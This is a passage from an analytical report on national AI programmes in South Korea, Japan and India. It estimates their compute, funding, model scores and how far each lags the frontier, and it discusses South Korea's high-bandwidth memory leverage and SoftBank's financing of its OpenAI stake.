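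The ministry organised a competition instead of backing one company. Fifteen consortia applied and it chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. About every six months, it would evaluate the models, drop the weakest team and give that team's resources to the others, until two remained at the end of 2026.

For the first round, the ministry rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams could use, and gave each team another $2 million to buy its own. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted. Kan and colleagues put the whole budget at about $350 million, enough to cover Anthropic's compute bill for three days.

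The ministry gives 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for the opinions of outside experts and 25 for user tests. NC AI came last in the first round, in January 2026. The ministry also disqualified Naver Cloud, because its model processed images and sound with components from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it had its own versions and could swap them in at any time. The ministry decided only after the teams had submitted their models that they could copy a foreign design but had to train every component themselves. Motif Technologies, the start-up with fewer than 30 people, then won a contest for the empty place.

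The second round ended in August. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, report the ministry's marks. The model sizes and the scores on Artificial Analysis's index come from Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*.

| Team | Parameters | Artificial Analysis score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
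| SK Telecom | 688 billion | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 250 billion | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 750 billion | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 314 billion | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, whose model scored highest of the four on the independent Artificial Analysis index. This was partly because of how the ministry converted index scores into points. The index was worth 25 points, and the ministry divided each score by four, which cut Motif's 16-point lead over LG to four. If it had given Motif the full 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, LG would have finished last, about a point behind Motif.

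Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Motif had done worse on usability and practical application (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). Kan and colleagues object that the user tests were not blind, so testers may have preferred famous names, and that criteria such as "ecosystem impact" favour large companies. The ministry's weights make sense for a programme meant to spread AI through Korean industry, but they are a poor way to find the team most likely to reach the frontier.

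### How far behind the Korean models are

According to the ministry, Motif 3's score of 47 ranked tenth in the world and was the highest for any model from outside the United States and China. This seems to conflict with Downing's October report, which gave Mistral Large 4 the same distinction for a score of 38. Either the scale changed between August and October or the later ranking left Motif out, so the two scores don't show whether France or Korea is ahead. Kan and colleagues also found Motif 3 well ahead of the best American open-weight models, from Thinking Machines and Nvidia. They estimate that all the compute for it, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

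The scores allow a rough estimate of the lag. Motif 3 came out in July, like Kimi K3, and ranked below it. Since K3 was four to five months behind the frontier, Motif 3 was probably at least five months behind. The three teams still in the tournament scored 10 to 16 points lower than Motif. Kan and colleagues say a gap of ten points has almost always meant a step change in capability, and give the move from GPT-4o to o1 as an example. OpenAI released the full versions of those models seven months apart. Adding seven months to Motif's lag puts the three teams about a year behind the frontier, or more.

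Korea does better in a count of notable models. Stanford HAI's latest AI Index lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, which came third. Epoch AI, which keeps the underlying list, has since added all four models from the second round. But a model can qualify as notable through wide use or influence without being near the frontier. Ryu has called Korea one of the world's three leading AI powers, and he is right by this count, though China had six times as many notable models.

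### What A.X K1 took to train

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, shows how small these projects are by frontier standards. Like Kimi K3, it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 33 billion out of 519 billion. It was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026).

The usual estimate of pretraining compute is six operations per active parameter per token. Two of them are the multiplication and addition needed to make a prediction, and the other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For A.X K1:

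6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

SK Telecom's own compute budget was slightly higher, at 2.5 × 10^24 operations, based on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips each running at 3.84 × 10^14 operations a second for 75 days. The company later raised the number of chips to 1,536, and the run took about 73 days. At peak speed, those chips would have done almost 10^25 operations in that time, so SK Telecom achieved somewhat more than a fifth of peak performance.

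The 10^26 threshold is fifty times the compute used to pretrain A.X K1. The cluster SK Telecom planned for would have needed about eight years to reach it. GPT-4, trained three years earlier, took ten times as much compute as A.X K1. Neither comparison includes the compute for experiments or for the training that follows pretraining.

But compute explains only part of the gap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the same month as the A.X K1 report, took about three times as much compute as A.X K1 and matched the American frontier of six months earlier. The rest of Moonshot's advantage probably comes from its data, its later training stages and its experience training earlier large models.

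SK Telecom's second entry, A.X K2, used even less compute. According to the company's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it pretrained the model on 8.2 trillion tokens, with a budget of about 70 days on 512 B200 chips. The model again has 33 billion active parameters, so the same formula gives 1.6 × 10^24, a fifth less than for A.X K1, whereas training compute at the frontier more than doubles in half a year. A.X K2 still outperformed A.X K1 across the board, by more than 30 percentage points on some tests, because SK Telecom chose its data more carefully. The company had 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text but only enough compute to train on about half of them, which suggests that chips limited it more than data did.

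### Ten thousand chips

After Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, the ministry similarly concluded that giving each team a little more compute would not close the gap. It went ahead with the tournament's third round, giving each team about 1,000 B200 chips, and moved the choice of finalists to February 2027. In October it added a separate frontier project. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data. Participating companies must match the state's money.

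An opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won, about $12 billion, in a hearing that 서 (2026) describes in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. That would cover Anthropic's compute bill for less than four months, and the state's share alone would cover about one month. Ryu told reporters that competing with the American companies as equals would be unrealistic, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. He aims for a model close to China's best.

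The budget is about $290,000 per chip, several times the chips' likely price, so it presumably also covers servers, networking and some years of operation. Nvidia says a Rubin chip trains models about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation. Ten thousand of them would therefore match the 35,000 chips that the US government approved for G42 in 2025, and either set could pass the 10^26 threshold in about five weeks.

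If the leaders' clusters keep growing fivefold a year from the size of OpenAI's Abilene site in December 2025, they will have about seventy times the compute of the Korean cluster by the end of 2027. Under the lag formula, that would put South Korea thirteen months behind. If private investment tripled the number of chips, the lag would fall to about ten months. China's best models are four to nine months behind, so Ryu's target is ambitious even if everything goes to plan. A Korean team would have to get as much out of each chip as Moonshot does.

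The money isn't certain either. It was to come from a new Future Response Fund, according to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). Parliament cut 6.4 trillion won from the fund's planned spending when it passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, according to 박's *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (2026). The AI project may therefore get less than the ministry asked for. By late October, the ministry had also not decided whether to set up a special company for the project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants it to define the goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different", according to Lee's *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026).

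Korea is buying many more chips than these 10,000. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000, up to 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. In March 2026 the government announced a further purchase programme worth about 2 trillion won, according to 최 (2026), in *'블랙웰' 넘어 '베라루빈'까지... 정부, 2조원 규모 GPU 인프라 강화사업 공고*. If the companies all pooled their chips, Korea could train a model of about the size the leaders were training in late 2025. But the companies have bought the chips for their own factories, cars and online services, so the government would have to persuade competitors to give up a large part of their compute for months.

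### Electricity and researchers

In July the government and several companies announced a plan for 8.4 gigawatts of data centres by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, at a cost of $919 billion. The first stage equals almost 9 percent of the country's record electricity demand, about 97 gigawatts in August 2024. South Korea's grid is not connected to any other country's. Many of its power stations are on the coasts, far from Seoul, where demand is highest, and local opposition has delayed transmission lines from the stations to the capital for years.

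Kan and colleagues think the timetable is achievable because the rules are favourable and President Lee Jae-myung treats the plan as part of his legacy. They identified three active sites totalling 4.4 gigawatts. The other sites have less time, since one approved this month would open in the spring of 2030 at the usual Korean pace of 40 months. Perhaps half of the first stage will be ready on time, and Kan and colleagues expect companies to sell much of the capacity to OpenAI or Anthropic.

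Power should not hold up the frontier project, because 10,000 Rubin chips need only 30 or 40 megawatts. Finding people to run them will be harder. South Korea's net loss rate of AI specialists to other countries is among the worst in the OECD. The ministry's 2027 budget includes 25 billion won for a generative-AI talent programme, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, which would pay about fifty junior researchers at OpenAI for a year. Kan and colleagues warn that Motif may now have to leave the country to find money and compute. Ryu has promised start-ups a fair chance to join the frontier project, and including Motif would be the easiest way to keep it in South Korea.

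### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips can process data much faster than ordinary memory can supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking eight or more memory chips, linking them with thousands of vertical connections and placing the stack right beside the processor.

To produce one token, A.X K1, for example, has to read its 33 billion active parameters, which take up 33 gigabytes at one byte each. The HBM on a single H200 delivers 4.8 terabytes a second, so this takes about 7 milliseconds. Ordinary server memory delivers about half a terabyte a second, so it would take about 66 milliseconds, and the processor would be idle for nearly all of that time.

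Only three companies make HBM in large quantities. In the third quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 57 percent of the market by revenue, Samsung 22 percent and the American company Micron 21 percent, according to Counterpoint Research. Samsung has since begun shipping the newest generation, HBM4, and has probably gained market share, but mostly from SK Hynix, so South Korea's total is probably still about four-fifths.

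Buyers had reserved the 2026 supply of HBM before the year began. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had sold all of its 2026 memory output, and Micron had sold its 2026 HBM by December. A gigabyte of HBM takes up roughly three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and new factories take years to build, so the makers cannot produce more HBM without making phone and computer memory scarcer. Kan and colleagues believe Nvidia has probably already secured large volumes for 2027 at favourable prices.

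### What Seoul could get for it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a chokepoint because so few companies make it that they could hurt buyers by withholding it. Without the Korean supply, Nvidia, Google and other designers could build perhaps a fifth of the AI chips they build now, and Micron has no spare capacity to replace it. On paper, few middle powers have more leverage than South Korea.

Seoul would find it very hard to impose an embargo, because it has no good alternative buyer. The obvious one is China, but since the end of 2024 American export rules have covered HBM made anywhere in the world with American technology, so SK Hynix and Samsung need a licence to sell it to Chinese customers. Their factories also depend on equipment, engineers and spare parts from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Washington could respond to an embargo by withdrawing these,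 as it did with Yangtze Memory in 2022. SK Hynix and Samsung also own large memory factories in China, and since the start of 2026 Washington has allowed them to bring in American tools only one year at a time.

Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, so an embargo would hurt Korea badly even without retaliation. The United States also keeps about 28,500 troops in the country. Korea itself faced export restrictions in 2019, when Japan limited sales of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed. The chipmakers found other suppliers, and by 2022 Japan's sales to Korea of one of the chemicals, hydrogen fluoride, had fallen by more than 80 percent.

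A quieter trade of cheaper memory for better access to Nvidia chips is more plausible, and may already be under way. SK Group has committed to two gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and SK Telecom's planned data centre will use Rubin systems with SK Hynix memory. The companies have not announced that Korea will get priority or guaranteed quantities. Kan and colleagues argue that closer ties with Nvidia should still help Korea plan for and obtain the newest chips, and that SK Hynix's shareholders will bear part of the cost through lower memory prices. Nvidia also has a reason to agree, because it wants customers other than the few American giants that are designing chips to replace its own.

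South Korea would find it harder to trade memory for access to models. SK Hynix and Samsung sell HBM to chip companies, and Washington, not Anthropic, ordered the June cut-off. The closest thing to a direct exchange is with OpenAI, which signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK in October 2025 for memory for its Stargate data centres. Even if OpenAI wanted to favour Korea in return, the American government could stop it. Samsung has partly hedged against that risk by investing in Mistral. The Korean government's best use of HBM is probably to ask for earlier chip deliveries, which Nvidia can grant without Washington's help as long as exports to Korea stay open. As suppliers, the memory makers could also matter to a restraint agreement, whether or not a Korean model reaches the frontier.

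## Japan and SoftBank

Japan's largest investment in AI is in an American company, OpenAI. SoftBank Group, a Tokyo investment company that also controls one of Japan's main mobile networks, has put $64.6 billion into it. The Japanese government has promised about a tenth as much for a large Japanese model.

### How SoftBank paid for its stake

SoftBank had invested $34.6 billion in OpenAI when it agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It paid the last of three instalments on 1 October and now owns about 13 percent of OpenAI, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment, so at that price the stake is worth about $100 billion.

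SoftBank raised much of the money by borrowing:

| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sale of its whole stake in Nvidia | $5.83 billion |
| March 2026 | Unsecured one-year bridge loan | $40 billion agreed, $30 billion drawn |
| August 2026 | Loan secured on OpenAI shares | $10 billion |
| September 2026 | Two-year loan from about 20 banks | $11.87 billion |

Only part of the Nvidia money was meant for OpenAI, according to Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025). Two American and three Japanese banks made the bridge loan (SoftBank Group, *Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). SoftBank announced in *Early Repayment of Bridge Loans* (2026) that it would repay the last $25.9 billion in September, six months early. The two newer loans total almost $22 billion (新浪网, *软银集团100亿美元贷款协议*,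 2026; Business Standard, *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, 2026), so SoftBank probably replaced most of the bridge loan with other debt.

SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings, and below 35 percent even in an emergency. A fall in OpenAI's value would raise that ratio without any new borrowing. Suppose OpenAI made up a third of the holdings and net debt stood at 25 percent. If OpenAI lost half its value, the ratio would rise to 30 percent, and if it became worthless, to 37.5 percent.

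SoftBank's results already rise and fall with OpenAI's valuation, which helped it earn a profit of ¥1.83 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Profit Jumps, Emboldens Masa Son to Bet More on OpenAI* (2026). From July to September it lost ¥1.1 trillion, about $7 billion. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) attributes $3.7 billion of charges to changed plans for buying power equipment for American data centres. SoftBank's finance chief said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment.

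Restraint in AI development would be expensive for SoftBank. Its shares fell by as much as 13 percent on one day in September, when calls for a slowdown pushed down AI stocks (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*). Japan's three largest banks have also lent to SoftBank. If SoftBank lost its entire stake in OpenAI, the loss would equal about 2 percent of Japan's annual output. That gives Tokyo a reason to hesitate over an agreement, but probably not a decisive one.

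### Stargate and the Ohio campus

SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate in January 2025, with plans to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years. SoftBank took charge of financing and OpenAI of operations.

SoftBank's largest project with OpenAI is a campus at a former uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will own the site, and OpenAI has secured about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there (OpenAI, 2026). At $25 billion a gigawatt, the chips alone would cost about $200 billion. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028 and the rest by 2032, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

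SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant for the campus. American officials say Japan is funding the plant's 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity under the two countries' 2025 trade deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). The plant will cost more than five times what Tokyo has promised for a Japanese model. Japanese companies hope to earn some of the money back. Twelve of them, including Hitachi, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric, have said they intend to help build power and AI infrastructure at the site, according to SoftBank Group's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026).

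Nvidia carries part of the risk in Ohio by backing the first 4.25 gigawatts, and would reportedly pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy had to sell the site at a loss. According to 李's *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, SB Energy had no data centre in operation when it drafted its listing documents last summer. It had given OpenAI about $5.5 billion in warrants (rights to buy its shares) to win it as a tenant, and it warned investors that it depended materially on OpenAI. SoftBank is therefore exposed to OpenAI both as a shareholder and as a landlord. SB Energy may put off its listing until next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

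### What the stake gives Japan

SoftBank's 13 percent stake in OpenAI does not give it control. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and no SoftBank executive is known to sit on the board. SoftBank announced the price, type of shares and financing of its investment, but mentioned no board seat or right to use OpenAI's models.

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI wouldn't protect Japan's access either. Export controls apply to American exporters regardless of who owns their shares, and in June the US government restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as well as Anthropic's models.

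Apart from profit, Japan's clearest gain is help with using the models. SoftBank (2025) announced in November 2025 that its joint venture with OpenAI had started work. The venture sells OpenAI's technology to Japanese companies and adapts it to their needs. SoftBank had also promised to spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for its own group. This may speed up adoption in Japan, but it teaches SoftBank's engineers to install models rather than train them. SoftBank has bought a financial return and some goodwill, as the Gulf funds have.

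SoftBank is also building its cloud business in America first. In July 2026 it set up SB Neo, a Delaware company that will rent out AI computing in the United States. In SoftBank Group's announcement, Junichi Miyakawa, who runs the mobile business, said the group was making progress towards securing 10 gigawatts of power and that gigawatt-scale data centres in Japan would follow "as soon as preparations are in place".

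### Noetra

The government's main attempt to build a large Japanese model is Noetra, a company that began work in July 2026. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) selected the SoftBank-led group for funding on 30 June (News On Japan, *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*). The group can receive up to ¥1 trillion, about $6.2 billion, over five years. The first year's share is ¥387.3 billion, and the rest depends on progress (Chen 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). That first payment, about $2.4 billion, would cover three weeks of Anthropic's compute spending.

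Noetra has 44 investors, led by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. Engineers on loan from these companies, the start-up Preferred Networks and a national research institute will do much of the work, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Noetra plans to start with a reasoning model from the fiscal year ending in March 2027, followed by a model that handles text, images, video and sound by fiscal 2028 and one that understands physical space by fiscal 2030.

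Japan has chosen to specialise in AI for factories because it finds it increasingly hard to catch the American and Chinese giants in fields such as cyber defence, according to a Nikkei report relayed by 快科技's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026). CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports that the government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040.

Japanese companies have manufacturing expertise and decades of factory data. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) calls Noetra a promising start for that reason. But China accounted for 54 percent of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan. Brookings therefore recommends that Japan concentrate on hospitals, power grids and other places where buyers would distrust a Chinese controller however low its price.

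The state is paying for Noetra's roughly 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, which should start running in June 2028 at Sakai, near Osaka. If each does the work of 3.5 chips of the previous generation, the cluster will match about 96,000 of those older chips, roughly what OpenAI had at Abilene two and a half years earlier, in December 2025. It could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, which would make Noetra a frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' test.

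If the leaders' clusters grow fivefold a year from the size of the Abilene site, they will be nearly sixty times as large as Noetra's in June 2028. By the lag formula, that would put Noetra about twelve months behind. Noetra would do this well only if it devoted the whole cluster to one general-purpose model and trained as efficiently as the leaders, but it plans to build more than one model, and not purely general-purpose ones.

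### Japanese models so far

SoftBank's model unit, SB Intuitions, has trained a model of about 460 billion parameters in its Sarashina series and sells a smaller one of 70 billion. In December 2025 SoftBank opened a cluster of 1,224 Nvidia Blackwell chips for this work, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025). That is a third of the number Mistral used for Large 4. SoftBank plans to expand the cluster to more than 4,000 chips, which would bring it level with Mistral, but it also intends to rent the machines to other Japanese companies and researchers (SoftBank, 2025).

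Preferred Networks, a Tokyo start-up that also designs its own AI processors, makes the PLaMo models. It trained a model with 100 billion parameters in 2024, then turned to smaller ones. It sells versions for finance, health care and manufacturing. Rakuten, an online retailer and bank, has models tuned mainly for Japanese speakers.

The National Institute of Informatics, a public research body, released one of the largest fully open models in December 2024, including its training data. The model has 172 billion parameters and was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, close to the figure for SK Telecom's A.X K1 a year later. The institute reported that its model beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Japanese tests, two years after GPT-3.5 became available to the public.

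Sakana AI, which former Google researchers founded in Tokyo in 2023, has taken a cheaper route and specialises in combining existing models. Axios reports that Sakana claims its Fugu Ultra system can match Anthropic's Mythos by using American companies' models as interchangeable parts. That could be a clever product, but it is little evidence of what Japan can train, because Sakana could not keep up that performance if Washington cut off the American models.

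Few independent scores exist for Japanese models. In the October ranking that Downing reported, any Japanese model on Artificial Analysis's index ranked below Mistral Large 4, which was eight months to a year behind the frontier. Japanese developers have also trained with less compute. A reasonable guess is that their models are one to two years behind the frontier.

### Two-thirds of the world's sovereign AI money

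Japan looks much stronger in the CNAS index, where a few large programmes give it and the Emirates nearly two-thirds of disclosed sovereign AI investment. The ten biggest spenders account for about 90 percent of the total, and countries outside that group rarely disclose more than a few hundred million dollars, so one very large Japanese promise is enough to change the ranking.

CNAS adds together official roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because governments' documents do not consistently distinguish them. The choice of measure can change the total substantially. For example, the government has promised Noetra a grant of ¥1 trillion, but the first year's allocation is ¥387 billion. The government's wider framework for chips and AI, announced in November 2024, promises more than ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030, but that figure combines subsidies with investments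 and loan guarantees, which cost the state nothing unless the borrower defaults.

The index covers government-backed projects that build computing capacity, models or data at home, so it also leaves out SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. It is a fair measure of how seriously the Japanese government takes AI, but a poor guide to how close Japan is to the frontier.

### Electricity and engineers

Noetra's cluster will need roughly 80 to 110 megawatts, which Japan can supply. A challenger on the American scale would need gigawatts, which would be hard to find. Japan imports nearly all its fuel and has restarted only about fifteen of the 54 reactors it had before the 2011 Fukushima accident. Eastern and western Japan also run their grids at different frequencies and can exchange only about two gigawatts, so spare power in one half is of limited use in the other. SoftBank has started a battery business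 at the Sakai site, partly to meet demand from AI, according to SoftBank (2026).

Skilled people are the tighter limit. *日本集結44家企業與輝達 共建工業AI主權算力* (吳, 2026) lists a shortage of software engineers and a long preference for hardware among the project's weaknesses. A 2019 survey for METI forecast that Japan could be short of up to 790,000 information technology workers by 2030. There is no official count of the far smaller group who have trained large models, but Japanese press reports in December 2025 put the planned Noetra team at about 100 engineers. Moonshot had three times as many employees when it released Kimi K3, and Noetra's engineers, unlike Moonshot's, will be on loan from firms that may want them back.

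### Rapidus

Japan is also trying to make advanced chips itself. Eight companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. Its factory at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, produced its first working test transistors in July 2025. Rapidus plans to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, about two years after the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC did. The government expects to have given Rapidus about ¥2.9 trillion by then, nearly three times the most it could give Noetra.

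Even a small factory could make AI chips in useful numbers. A wafer holds about sixty chips of the largest size that can be printed, so 5,000 wafers a month would yield 150,000 good chips a month if half were faulty. Reaching that yield will be difficult for Rapidus, which has never made chips for sale. It also needs customers with designs good enough to replace Nvidia's, and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea or Micron. A new processor usually takes two or three years to design and bring into production. Rapidus is therefore unlikely to change how much compute Japan can train on before 2030, and Noetra will depend on American export policy in the meantime.

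### Investor or developer

Japan already invests in American AI and supplies it, and is much more likely to continue doing both than to have a frontier developer of its own. Its strongest position as a supplier is in the equipment and materials that chip factories everywhere need. For Japan to have a frontier developer, Noetra would first have to change its purpose, get its chips sooner and keep its borrowed engineers.

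SoftBank invested $30 billion in OpenAI this year, $5 billion more than the chips in a one-gigawatt data centre would cost. Banks lent against shares in OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, but they would be far more cautious about lending to a Japanese laboratory with no comparable product. The Japanese government could borrow the money instead, though it has shown no sign of wanting to spend on that scale.

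By 2029, Japan will most likely have a capable developer that is a year or more behind the leaders in general ability and perhaps closer to them in robotics. The government would have real control over it, because METI releases the money in stages and could withhold the next payment. If Japan signed a restraint agreement, the government could therefore make Noetra comply, but Japan's signature would have no legal effect on OpenAI, however many OpenAI shares SoftBank owned.

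## India and Russia

India and Russia are short of AI chips and of money to buy them. India can legally import almost any chip, but its government has spent little on them. Russia has been unable to buy them legally since 2022 and spends much of its budget on the war in Ukraine.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore over five years, according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026) from PIB, the government press office. A crore is ten million, so this is about $1.1 billion, or what Anthropic spends on compute in ten days. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the year to March 2026 and later cut that to ₹800 crore, according to *India AI Mission* (2026) from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank. By 9 February 2026, almost two years into the mission, the agency that runs it had received ₹401 crore, or 4 percent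 of the five-year total, according to a parliamentary reply cited by veda.ng, a personal site.

Private companies buy and own the chips in the IndiaAI Mission's shared pool, and the government pays part of the rent for approved users. The pool had reached 38,231 chips by March (*IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem*, 2026). The government advertises a price of ₹65 an hour, about 70 US cents, but that is the rate for one of the weaker chips. An H100 costs about ₹140 an hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

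India's first round of bidding brought in 12,896 H100s. Running together at 40 percent of peak speed, they would need more than seven months to do 10^26 operations. No team could run them all together, though, because they are spread across the data centres of ten companies.

Most of the pool has stood idle. According to a letter seen by The Economic Times and relayed by veda.ng, users had been allotted 12,638 of 33,099 committed chips and were running 7,418. In October an official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" in India, and the government now plans to let the owners rent their chips to foreign customers. Some of the causes are administrative. In interviews for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), a consultant complained of a seven-day limit on leases. A research manager also said that much of the hardware suits running models better than training them. But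 a team ready to train a large model would probably have put up with the paperwork, so the idle chips also suggest that India has few such teams.

The teams that do train models get most of the help. By October, 16 grants to model builders accounted for 83 percent of the ₹12.75 billion in promised compute subsidies, and researchers and students got 0.8 percent, according to an analysis by ThePrint that Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*

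In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 and Cerebras announced another supercomputer for India, with a peak of 8 exaflops, roughly equal to 8,000 H100s. It will operate under Indian data rules but use American processors.

### Sarvam and the other funded teams

The best-known company in the mission is Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up. The government reportedly assigned it 4,096 H100s for six months at a cost of ₹247 crore, with a subsidy covering ₹99 crore (about $11 million). The government may convert the subsidy into a stake of 1 to 2 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

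In February 2026 Sarvam announced two models that it had trained from scratch in India, one with 106 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) compared them in April with open models:

| Model | Developer | Score in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | OpenAI (US) | 33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral (France) | 27 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Z.ai (China) | 23 |
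| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam (India) | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | Sarvam (India) | 12 |
| Sarvam M, adapted from Mistral Small | Sarvam (India) | 8 |

Sarvam 105B beat GLM-4.5-Air on multi-step tasks. But it did badly on a hard test of using a computer's command line, scoring 1.5 percent against GLM-4.5-Air's 20.5 percent. On a test of factual knowledge, it often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

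GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025, seven months before Sarvam's announcement, when Chinese models trailed the frontier by about seven months on average. Sarvam was therefore at least fourteen months behind. Its model is also small, using about 10 billion parameters per token. If Sarvam trained it on ten trillion tokens, as SK Telecom did with A.X K1, pretraining took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Six months on 4,096 H100s would allow about forty times as many. Sarvam also had other models to train and experiments to run, but chips were probably not its main constraint.

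The mission's other teams have less ambitious goals. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government has picked 20 proposals, eight of them for small language models. Gnani makes a model that turns speech directly into speech. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released Param2, which covers 22 Indian languages, according to Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission*.

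In July Sarvam announced that it was developing a larger model, with more than a trillion parameters, at a fifth of its foreign rivals' price (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). An AI-written news item, 金融界's *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026), gives the deadline as six months, which would be the end of January 2027. Sarvam has raised $345 million this year, which is 87 percent of all the money that went to Indian-language AI start-ups (Das, *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports*, 2026) and a tenth of Mistral's September round.

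Meanwhile, Sarvam's business is moving elsewhere. In November it made the former head of Google Cloud in India its president, which Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) interprets as a shift in priorities. It also began offering Chinese open-weight models to customers, and critics asked why a subsidised national champion was selling them. The government answered that its aid had paid only for Indian models, and Sarvam said the service runs on chips it had bought privately, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Mistral also resells a Chinese model, and this is sensible business, but Sarvam would have less reason to do it if its own models were competitive.

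### Gigawatts for other people's models

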